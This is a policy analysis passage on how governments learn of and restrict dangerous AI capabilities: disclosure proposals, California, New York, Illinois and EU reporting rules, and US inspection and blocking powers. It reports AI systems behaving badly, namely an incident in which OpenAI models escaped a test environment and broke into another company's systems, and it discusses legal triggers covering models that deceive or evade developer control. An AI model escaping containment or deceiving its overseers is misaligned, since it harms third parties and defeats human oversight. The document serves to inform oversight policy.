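O'Brien and colleagues proposed a fuller system, called coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities, in June 2024, while the order was still in force. It applies a practice from cybersecurity to the capabilities of AI models. In cybersecurity, a person who finds a flaw in a program customarily tells its maker in private and publishes the details only after the maker has had time to fix it.

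The finder, the person who discovers a dangerous capability, might be a member of the developer's staff, a government tester, a contractor or an independent researcher. The finder reports the capability to a coordinator, an office that collects reports, ranks them by urgency and forwards the important ones to defenders, meaning anyone who can act against the threat. For example, a government agency can warn hospitals or power companies, the AI developer can restrict the model, and firms that rent out computing power can tighten their security. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the capability becomes public.

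Kraprayoon and colleagues estimated that the coordinator would receive between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, at first mostly from five to ten companies, and budgeted $8 million a year for 15 staff and their systems. The agency that knew most about each kind of threat would lead a working group on it. The National Nuclear Security Administration, for example, would be a natural choice for nuclear weapons. Reports of threats to hundreds or thousands of lives would go to the President and the National Security Council.

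They argued for reporting capabilities as well as incidents because a warning can prevent the worst incidents, while an incident report can only help prevent the next one. This was mostly a precaution in 2024. They saw no immediate concern that that year's models could meaningfully help attackers, so they proposed a small "fire alarm" that the government could later expand into continuous monitoring. Since then, Anthropic has restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking skill and has begun to treat its models as possibly able to help make known biological weapons. The condition they set for expanding the system has arguably been met, but the system does not exist.

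### One capability from discovery to patch

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model on software that controls the pumps in water plants. In 4 of 20 attempts, the model finds a previously unknown flaw and writes code that takes over the pumps.

The testers first repeat the result to rule out a mistake. They record which tools the model had, how much computing it used and how much skill its user would need. On day 7 they send this information to the coordinator. They keep the working attack code in their laboratory because the coordinator can judge the danger without it.

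The coordinator checks whether other developers have reported anything similar, which no single company could do. The answer matters because a skill shared by three companies' models is likely to reach the public soon. On day 10 the coordinator alerts the software's maker and the agency responsible for water systems. The maker has a patch ready by day 45. Water plants cannot restart their pumps whenever an update arrives, so most are not safe until day 105.

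If the developer had told nobody until it released the model on day 90, the same 98 days of work would have begun then and ended on day 188. Anyone with access to the model could have attacked the plants in the meantime. If a rival published an equally skilled model on day 60, early reporting would reduce the time the plants were exposed from 128 days to 45.

The patch fixes one flaw, but the model can still find others, so a capability report stays useful for longer than an ordinary bug report. In this case, the developer could give the software's maker early access to the model so that its engineers could search for similar flaws before criminals do. O'Brien and colleagues describe a similar outcome in their own cyber scenario, in which the government and AI developers use a newly discovered offensive capability to defend critical infrastructure.

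Biology has no equivalent of a patch that a company can write in five weeks. In the other scenario, an improved open-source design tool makes it easier to design pathogens, and early reports at most let governments follow progress and develop countermeasures gradually. The head start from a report probably helps most where defenders can act quickly, which at present means cybersecurity.

### What the state laws require

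None of the three American state laws on frontier models would have required the developer in the invented case to send its report on day 7.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its full text, which the legal database AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
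- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

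Only the deception clause can apply before anybody is hurt, and it covers what a model has done rather than what it can do. The clause on stolen parameters is narrow. If thieves copied an entire frontier model, the developer would not have to report it as a critical safety incident until someone was injured or the theft led to a catastrophe.

The definition of catastrophic risk leaves another gap. For weapons, it covers expert-level help to a human user, but for cyberattacks it covers only conduct that the model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal directs the model step by step through an attack on a water plant, the attack may fall outside the definition, even though many cybersecurity tests try to measure this kind of uplift.

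The law also requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds and tests for them. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. These duties are useful, but the summaries are not due until the release date. In the invented case that is day 90, and the summary would reach the software's maker and the attackers on the same day. The developer must also send the state periodic summaries of the risks from internal use, which could reveal some capabilities earlier.

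California's legislators had considered a more direct trigger for reporting. Committee amendments described in a California State Assembly analysis would have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded their capability thresholds. A later California Legislature analysis notes that the bill's definition of "dangerous capabilities" had been merged into "catastrophic risk". The enacted law still justifies incident reporting as a way for the government to respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge", but a report due only after an incident is poorly suited to that purpose.

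New York's law follows the same pattern. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version had broader triggers, which National Law Review says included the theft or escape of a model's parameters, the critical failure of technical controls, and unauthorised use of a model. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has California's four triggers but a much shorter deadline. It also allows the office that runs the scheme to consider additional reporting requirements. New York might therefore be able to introduce capability reports by regulation, although a developer could argue in court that such a rule exceeded what the legislature intended.

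Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same four triggers and adds yearly independent audits from 2028. MultiState reports in *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* that advocates had failed to get audits into either earlier law. An auditor would check whether a developer had followed its own framework, including its procedures for testing capabilities. This makes it harder for a developer to test less rigorously than its published framework requires, but the developer still writes that framework.

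All three states limit these duties to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials can check the amount of computation more easily than a model's abilities, but it is a rough guide to danger. O'Brien and colleagues note that abilities now found only in the most advanced models may later appear in less advanced ones, or emerge when someone adds better tools. California's legislators acknowledged in the act that smaller developers' models may one day need further legislation.

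### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to report some models even if no incident has occurred. The duty covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those with high-impact capabilities. Under *Article 51, EU AI Act*, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the criteria, or of learning that it will (European Commission, *Article 52*).

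The Commission can receive this notice before the model is finished, which is earlier than anything the American states require, but it mainly learns that a large model exists. In the invented case, the provider's notice would not have to mention water plants. The Commission gets more detail through the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Providers that sign the Code agree to send the Commission a report on each model's risks, including how they evaluated the model, around the time they release it.

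The Act requires providers to report incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets specific deadlines, from 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. The deadline for a serious security breach, including the theft of a model's parameters, is 5 days, so a theft would have to be reported in Europe even if it had not led to an injury, as California's definition requires. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, signatories must also keep track of relevant information throughout a model's life, even before any incident occurs.

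The Commission has given developers only partial guidance on these duties. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* describes draft guidance that defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or serious harm to a person. The draft covers AI systems in high-risk uses such as hiring, but not the separate duty on general-purpose models. In November 2025, the Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents involving those models (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

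| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Mostly 1 January 2027 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | Same as California | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (presumed above 10²⁵ operations) |
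| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Same as California | Same as California | Serious incident; also, a model meeting the systemic-risk criteria |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York | Incidents: without undue delay (2 to 15 days under the Code); new models: two weeks |
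| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What becomes public | Framework; test summaries at release; yearly anonymised incident summary from 2027 | Framework; test summaries at release; yearly incident summary from 2028 | Test summaries at release; framework and audit findings from 2028; yearly incident summary from 2029 | List of models with systemic risk; summaries of safety documents where needed |
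| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American penalties are small for the companies concerned. They apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so California's maximum is at most 0.2% of that revenue. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report incidents, but the penalty clauses do not mention them. A European fine could be far larger. The Commission gained the power to enforce the European rules on 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Before fining a provider, it must send the company its preliminary findings and consider the reply, under procedural rules published on EUR-Lex.

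An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 also shows how narrow the state reporting triggers are. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. Nobody is known to have been injured, and nothing suggests damage close to a billion dollars. Only the deception clause could have applied, and lawyers could argue about whether escaping a test environment counts as deceiving the developer. California's law probably did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

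### The House bill of June 2026

On 25 June 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a federal bill that would require developers to report capabilities as well as incidents. The Secretary of Commerce would decide which models pose significant risks, giving particular weight to their capabilities, and designate them as covered. A developer would have seven days to report once it knew, or reasonably believed, that something reportable had occurred.

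Three of the triggers are capabilities. One is materially helping cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure, and another is helping people obtain weapons they could not otherwise make, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones. Both count only if they are great enough that they could pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. The third is speeding up or automating AI research, but the bill requires evidence that the model has shown this ability "when unprompted". This condition is odd because developers usually discover what a model can do by giving it a task.

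Other triggers cover attempts to evade human control, theft or attempted theft of a model's parameters, and near misses, where only luck or an outsider's action prevented harm. The bill exempts some evasive behaviour that testers deliberately provoked, but it has no such exemption for cyber or weapons capabilities, so a developer that discovered them in a test would have to report them. In the invented case, the developer's report would be due by day 7. The escape of OpenAI's models would probably have required a report too, since the bill lists unauthorised access to systems as a trigger.

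In *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office presents the bill as a way for the government to learn "when something goes wrong", but the bill's capability triggers apply even when nothing has gone wrong yet. Missing the deadline could cost up to $2 million, and each further day would count as a separate offence, so a report 30 days late could in theory cost $60 million.

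The bill is unlikely to pass. In July, LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) showed it in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce with one sponsor and no amendments. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Even if it passed, it might not replace the state rules. Illinois and New York would let developers follow a federal reporting law instead of the state's, but only if the federal law were at least substantially equivalent. The bill's seven-day deadline is more than twice as long as the states' 72 hours, and the bill does not require independent audits, which Illinois would also expect.

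Another proposal in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would send incident reports to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Developers would have 72 hours to report, and three of the bill's four triggers require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. A third bill, described in House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, would set up a voluntary programme for reporting flaws in AI systems. A draft in the U.S. Senate (2026) defines a frontier model as one that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at dangerous tasks. That wording, much of which echoes the 2023 order, would bring latent capabilities into federal law. Some bills would go further and let the government block a model.

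### Vague triggers

Capabilities are harder to define and date than incidents such as deaths, because they become apparent gradually, as testers improve their methods and experts argue about the results. The House bill covers cyber capabilities that "could" help attacks on a scale that "could" pose serious risks, so almost any recent frontier model might qualify. It can also be unclear when the seven-day clock starts. Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.1 may be able to help people make known biological weapons rested on many tests and expert opinions. A regulator might say that the company reasonably believed this when the first high score arrived, while the company might say that it did so only after the final review.

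Many of the experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed complained, without prompting, that existing definitions were too vague. Vague definitions can lead companies to report too much, to avoid penalties for staying silent, or too little, if they fear that a report outside the definition will have no legal protection. The researchers point to CyberTipline, the American hotline for reports of child sexual abuse material, which has had trouble managing the reports it receives. At the top of the expected range, each of the coordinator's 15 staff would handle about 67 reports a year, which is manageable if most are routine but not if every report needs new testing.

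Standard forms and agreed categories of urgency would reduce the burden of reporting. Kraprayoon and colleagues suggest adapting a system that the US cybersecurity agency already uses to rank software flaws. The House bill would instruct the Commerce Department to describe the reportable categories clearly. At first, a trigger that is too broad seems safer than one that is too narrow, because a missing report could leave defenders with no head start, while an unnecessary one takes some staff time. Officials can narrow the definition once they have seen a few hundred reports.

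### Leaks

A capability report is itself dangerous because a reader can learn from it which model to steal or imitate and what to use that model for. It may also reveal a company's trade secrets. Kraprayoon and colleagues found that fear of leaks is one reason companies might not alert the authorities.

The state laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests, and the House bill would do the same for everything a developer submits. Confidentiality also depends on how many people see a report. From January 2027, a developer operating in all three states may have to report one incident to four state offices. Under the House bill, the Commerce Department would have to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours about any report of an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm. The department would have 30 days to tell them about supplemental reports, which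 developers file as they learn more. It could also share reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies.

A two-part report would avoid some of this risk, with a short summary for wide circulation and technical details only for the few people who will work on the response. Members of Congress need to know that a model can attack water plants, but not how. The House bill requires a "detailed description", but it would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write procedures for protecting sensitive information, and the department could limit who reads the details.

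### The incentive not to look

If developers have to report only what they know, they can reduce their reporting duties by testing less. A company that tests thoroughly will find more to report than one that runs a few easy tests, and each report could lead to regulatory scrutiny, lawsuits or bad publicity. Such a rule would add legal risk to good elicitation, which is already expensive.

The House bill includes a safe harbour to protect developers that report. Courts could not use a report as evidence against the developer that submitted it, and governments could not use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. Officials could still use the information to prevent a risk to public safety or national security, and anyone who obtained the same facts independently could still sue. It is unclear when the exception for preventing risks would override the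 ban on regulation. If the Commerce Department learned from a report that a model was dangerous and ordered the developer to restrict it, the department could defend the order as prevention, but the developer could object that it was prohibited regulation. Under a narrow reading of the exception, the government could do little about a danger it learned of from a report, while a broad reading would leave developers with little protection.

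Kraprayoon and colleagues propose another kind of safe harbour, for information that AI companies share with each other. Competitors that exchange details of their products risk breaking antitrust law, but Congress or the Federal Trade Commission could make an exception for safety information. Such an exception would have helped in the invented case, where other developers needed to check whether their own models had the same skill.

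Protecting reports makes testing less risky for developers but does not require them to test. The House bill does not require developers to look for dangerous capabilities. The EU requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, and the American states require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Duties to test and to report are probably both needed, because a developer can satisfy either one alone without telling the government anything useful.

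### Protection for staff who speak up

A company may also know about a danger and not report it. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) asked where a whistleblower would report such a danger, and proposed a voluntary national reporting hub. California and Illinois have since given some employees a legal route for reporting.

In both states, a developer may not punish an employee whose job covers safety risks for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give whoever uses it monthly updates on the investigation. California also requires a company to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed an employee anyway, once the employee shows that speaking up contributed to the dismissal.

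These protections cover an employee who warns the attorney general about a danger that has not yet harmed anyone, even when the company has no incident to report. For some biological capabilities, this may be the only way a state government would hear of the danger before release. But the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial, which could be hard to show from a disputed test result.

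Neither New York's final law nor the House bill has a whistleblower section, although National Law Review described protections against retaliation in the earlier version of New York's law. In California and Illinois, the special protection covers only employees whose work involves these risks, and other staff must rely on ordinary whistleblower law. Outside evaluators, who may have signed confidentiality agreements, are in an even weaker position. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers set up clear procedures for receiving reports from independent researchers, but a researcher whom the company ignored would still need somewhere else to report the finding.

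## Can governments inspect or block a model before release?

In the United States, the government can inspect a frontier model before release if the developer agrees. No American law requires developers to get approval first, but in June 2026 federal officials forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of another. The European Union has explicit legal powers to examine and restrict models, though it does not approve them in advance either. Three proposals in Congress would give American practice a stronger legal basis, but they differ over who should do the testing and how easily the government could stop a release.

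### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The order is mainly about cybersecurity, but its section on frontier models gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a test and a procedure.

The test is a classified benchmark of how well AI models can attack computer systems. Officials had to set the score at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the designation after consulting White House and cybersecurity officials. The state laws on incident reporting apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, but the NSA's designation depends on what a model can do. It could therefore include a small model that is unusually good at hacking and leave out a much larger one that is not.

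The procedure is voluntary, and officials had to design it with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the two sides choose together. Government access may therefore begin long before the public release. For example, if a company planned to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 March 2027 and to everyone on 1 May, inspectors could start work on 30 January.

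Thirty days is about twice as long as METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1, but it is the maximum, and a developer in a hurry might offer less.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could guide a novice through growing a virus but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify, even though biological weapons are the other main hazard developers test for. The order also does not specify what happens after a worrying result. It sets no pass mark and gives inspectors no power to delay a launch.

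The order states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use that section to require licences, but another clause preserves any authority agencies already have under other laws. An agency with such authority can still stop a release, and the Commerce Department used authority of this kind ten days later.

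The order also set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in which the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency work with companies to find software flaws, check them and distribute patches. It resembles the coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2024, except that it handles software flaws rather than reports of what a model can do. If inspectors working under the order see an unreleased model find flaws, the clearinghouse could start distributing patches for them.

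### What is known about the framework

Officials finished the framework in August and have kept it secret. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The technology news site The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. Outsiders therefore know about the framework mainly from the order that called for it.

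Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because developers could otherwise train their models on its questions, deliberately or by accident, making the scores much less meaningful. Attackers could also learn from the tasks which skills worry the NSA most. But secrecy makes the benchmark's sensitivity even harder to judge than the sensitivity of companies' own tests. Outside researchers cannot check how many attempts the testers gave a model, or whether they used a version without its refusals. The order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to the officials.

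### Two interventions in one month

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. It lifted the controls on 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request, and the government cleared a wider release in July.

Export controls can stop a model's release within the United States as well as abroad. They normally stop companies from sending sensitive technology to other countries without a licence, but American rules can also treat sharing it with a foreign citizen inside the country as an export. A company that sells access to a model over the internet has customers in many countries, and it may not know the nationality of its customers in the United States. A restriction on foreign access can therefore push the company to switch the model off for everyone.

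Anthropic was legally required to comply, and its models were already in use. OpenAI agreed to a request before most of its customers had received the model. In neither case did the government stop a model before anyone outside the company could use it.

The evidence the officials relied on is much harder to establish. The deadline for the NSA's benchmark was 1 August, seven weeks after the action against Anthropic and five weeks after OpenAI's preview began. Officials may have had early benchmark results, intelligence about foreign hackers, or the companies' own test scores. The benchmark is classified, so it has no public score that could explain either decision.

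Claude Mythos Preview's published results in cyber tests were already a reason for concern about Anthropic's models. But they do not explain why the Commerce Department acted on 12 June rather than in April, when Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was too capable for general release, or why the danger was acceptable by 1 July. A model does not normally lose a skill in 19 days, so if the skill was the reason for the controls, something else probably changed, such as the safeguards, the list of customers or the officials' assessment of the risk. Each would set a different precedent for the next developer, who cannot tell which one applied.

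### Licensing without published rules

Conner calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) similarly write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. The timing supports this view, since OpenAI accepted a limited launch two weeks after the Commerce Department had forced a competitor to withdraw its products. Any company in that position would find a voluntary request hard to refuse.

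If this is licensing, it lacks the published criteria and right of appeal that licensing usually includes. A drug company knows roughly what its trials have to show and can challenge a refusal, but an AI developer cannot study the NSA's benchmark in advance. The order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. Export controls are especially hard to challenge because the main law behind them, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts most decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies. A company could still argue that officials had violated the Constitution, but a judge might decide that claim without considering whether the model was dangerous.

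Secret rules also prevent outsiders from telling whether officials treat companies equally. The government might be stricter with a company it dislikes, or allow the release of a dangerous model because its developer is an important supplier.

However, two interventions in one month do not establish a permanent system. Anthropic has released stronger models since July, including Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2, so the arrangement evidently does not stop most releases. But if companies believe they have to ask permission, the government is still running a licensing system, even if it rarely refuses. A better test would be what happens to a developer that declines to take part, but none is publicly known to have done so.

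### The case for early, confidential inspection

Federal inspectors know things that companies do not. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* cites the government's access to classified intelligence, its expertise in defence against cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and its secure computing facilities. This matters most for weapons whose details are secret, because a company's staff may lack the classified knowledge to judge whether a model's advice on a nuclear weapon is correct.

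Inspection before the first release also gives defenders a head start, as an early capability report would. But a month is often too short for every hospital or power plant to install a patch.

Developers may be more willing to give inspectors a version of a model without safeguards, or explain how they trained it, if they trust the government to keep the information from competitors. The order requires protections for intellectual property and against insiders who might leak or steal a model.

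Some companies want the government to go further than a voluntary framework, and Microsoft has called for mandatory government testing. Under the present arrangement, a company that takes part loses up to a month to any rival that declines. A requirement would remove that disadvantage.

These are good reasons to hide the tests and results, but not the rules. The government could publish who makes the decision, how long it may take, what grounds justify a delay, and how many models it inspected and delayed each year. Publishing this would not help an attacker. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants a "fair and clearly defined procedure" for prohibiting, restricting or pausing a model in the most serious cases. That procedure could rely on a secret benchmark if a judge or another independent official with a security clearance could examine the results.

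Staffing is a practical limit on any of these schemes. OpenAI's plan would give much of the testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that already tests models by agreement with developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the plan's testing requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI can keep up with every release. If five developers each released six models a year and each inspection took 30 days, CAISI would be inspecting two or three models at a time, on average. A well-funded office could manage that, but it could overwhelm a small one, especially if several developers released models in the same week.

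### Testing by allies

Other governments also want to see models early, and one government's inspection may delay another's. The United States has asked to inspect models before the UK AI Security Institute does. Suppose a developer has 40 days between finishing a model and giving it to its first partners. If American inspectors take 30 of those days and nobody else can start until they finish, the British institute has 10. It would be even worse off if the secret framework restricted sharing with foreign governments. Whether it does is one of the questions Conner raises.

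Giving the British institute less time would also hurt the United States, because the institute has its own tests and methods, and American officials would lose an independent check on their results. One argument for letting one country go first is that each additional copy of an unreleased model is another chance for someone to steal it. Both governments could reduce that risk by testing on the developer's computers at the same time.

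The European Union has more legal power than either. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model for systemic risks and ask for access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses. Such a decision would have a published legal basis, and the provider could challenge a fine in the EU's courts, so it would have much more protection than Anthropic had under the June export controls.

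But a provider can launch a model in Europe without waiting for the Commission's approval. The Act covers models placed on the European market, and a developer could argue that a model available only to a few vetted partners is not on the market. For a restricted model, the Commission may therefore depend on the developer's cooperation, so it matters that the EU has agreed to examine Mythos.

### Outside auditors by 31 December

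The White House is also encouraging private inspection. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 4 October, President Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it.

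Six companies agreed with the task force to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, but the pledges remain voluntary, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Hashim and colleagues reported on 4 December that the task force had "set" the deadline, which suggests more compulsion than there was. By 31 December, each company is also to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee.

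The companies' auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could meet its commitment by signing a contract on 31 December, then release several models before the auditor reported anything. An auditor working for the developer under a voluntary accord also has no power to stop a release. The accord could still be useful if auditors get full access to the companies' test results, because directors would find it hard to ignore a written warning.

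### The bills in Congress

Three proposals from late 2026 would replace these informal arrangements with law. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a revised FRONTIER Act in November. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has introduced the MONITOR Act.

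| | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent organisations with a federal licence | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations |
| Condition for release | No approval needed | Model must meet federal safety standards | Government approval |
| How the government can block a model | Emergency order by the Secretary of Commerce | Decision by the Secretary of Commerce, with emergency powers | Refusal of approval |
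| Review | Hearing, then federal court (July version) | "Due process", in the sponsors' words | Ordinary court review of agency decisions, unless the bill changes it |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The FRONTIER Act relies on private inspectors, which it calls independent verification organisations. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan, the July version requires the largest developers to hire one. These are companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development, measured over three years. The organisation can see unredacted records at any time. It checks whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk that remains.

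That standard could be very permissive. A 1% chance of a $1 billion disaster has an expected cost of $10 million, which is far less than the plausible benefits of a popular model. An inspector who weighed expected costs against benefits in this way might approve almost anything, so the bill would need a clearer rule for rare but enormous harms. The developer also pays its own inspector, which is a familiar conflict of interest. The July version would have the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, report every year on whether the inspectors were independent of the industry.

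An inspector that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order needs only a preliminary finding and expires after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then challenge the order in the federal courts in Washington. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

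These rules would have changed the reasons officials had to give in June more than how fast they acted. A provisional order issued on 12 June could have lasted until 27 July, much longer than the actual restrictions, which lasted 19 days. But the order would have had to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and Anthropic could have demanded a hearing. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could no longer use export controls for that purpose, although it might claim another reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

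The bill's emergency power is better suited to dangers that are already visible than to latent capabilities that inspectors have inferred from tests, because it requires an "imminent" risk, which the bill defines as one that is present or impending. When a test shows that an unreleased model can help with a cyberattack, there may be no one planning an attack. The Secretary could argue that releasing the model makes the risk impending, but the developer would answer that its safeguards will prevent misuse.

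The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues call the strongest of the three, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before public release. The Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, without waiting for an emergency. CAISI could also make a company limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and keep a specified degree of human oversight, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

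In the sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the emergency power "targeted" and says it is limited to models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy, a Utah Republican, stresses clear rules and an outside check on companies' work. The announcement promises due process but doesn't explain how a company would appeal. Beyer says the sponsors are still seeking comments, so this may change.

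The MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system. Independent organisations would test advanced models, and developers could not release them until the government approved. The Institute for Security and Technology's warning about CAISI's capacity applies to every version, but the effects of delay differ. Under an emergency power, developers can release any model the regulator hasn't stopped, so a slow regulator lets dangerous models reach the public. Under a licence, developers have to wait for approval, so a slow regulator holds up harmless models, which mostly affects developers and their customers. The institute also suggests that with only about five frontier laboratories, government-run testing could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. On this point, the SAFE AI Act has an advantage over the other two bills.

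Appeals matter because even good tests will sometimes be wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, a regulator that blocked every model the test flagged would stop 140 dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones, so more than a fifth of the blocked companies would have a good case on appeal. It would also approve 60 dangerous models, and nobody would appeal those approvals. A system that reviews only refusals will tend to miss these more dangerous mistakes, so the regulator should be able to reopen an approval when new evidence appears.

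Federal proposals have changed quickly on whether states may regulate AI. A Senate draft in September would have let the federal government block unsafe models but also overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties like those in California, New York and Illinois. The November revision made the act's rules a federal minimum and added a risk category for AI systems that improve themselves, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). California has proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories. If both federal and Californian proposals became law, a developer might need to satisfy inspectors from both governments before releasing a model.

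Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. A new law can have this effect because the government's current powers, though not designed for AI, have few limits. The FRONTIER Act's exclusive-procedure clause would also remove some of those powers. Companies would gain predictability, and the government would lose some freedom to act on dangers not foreseen when the law was written.

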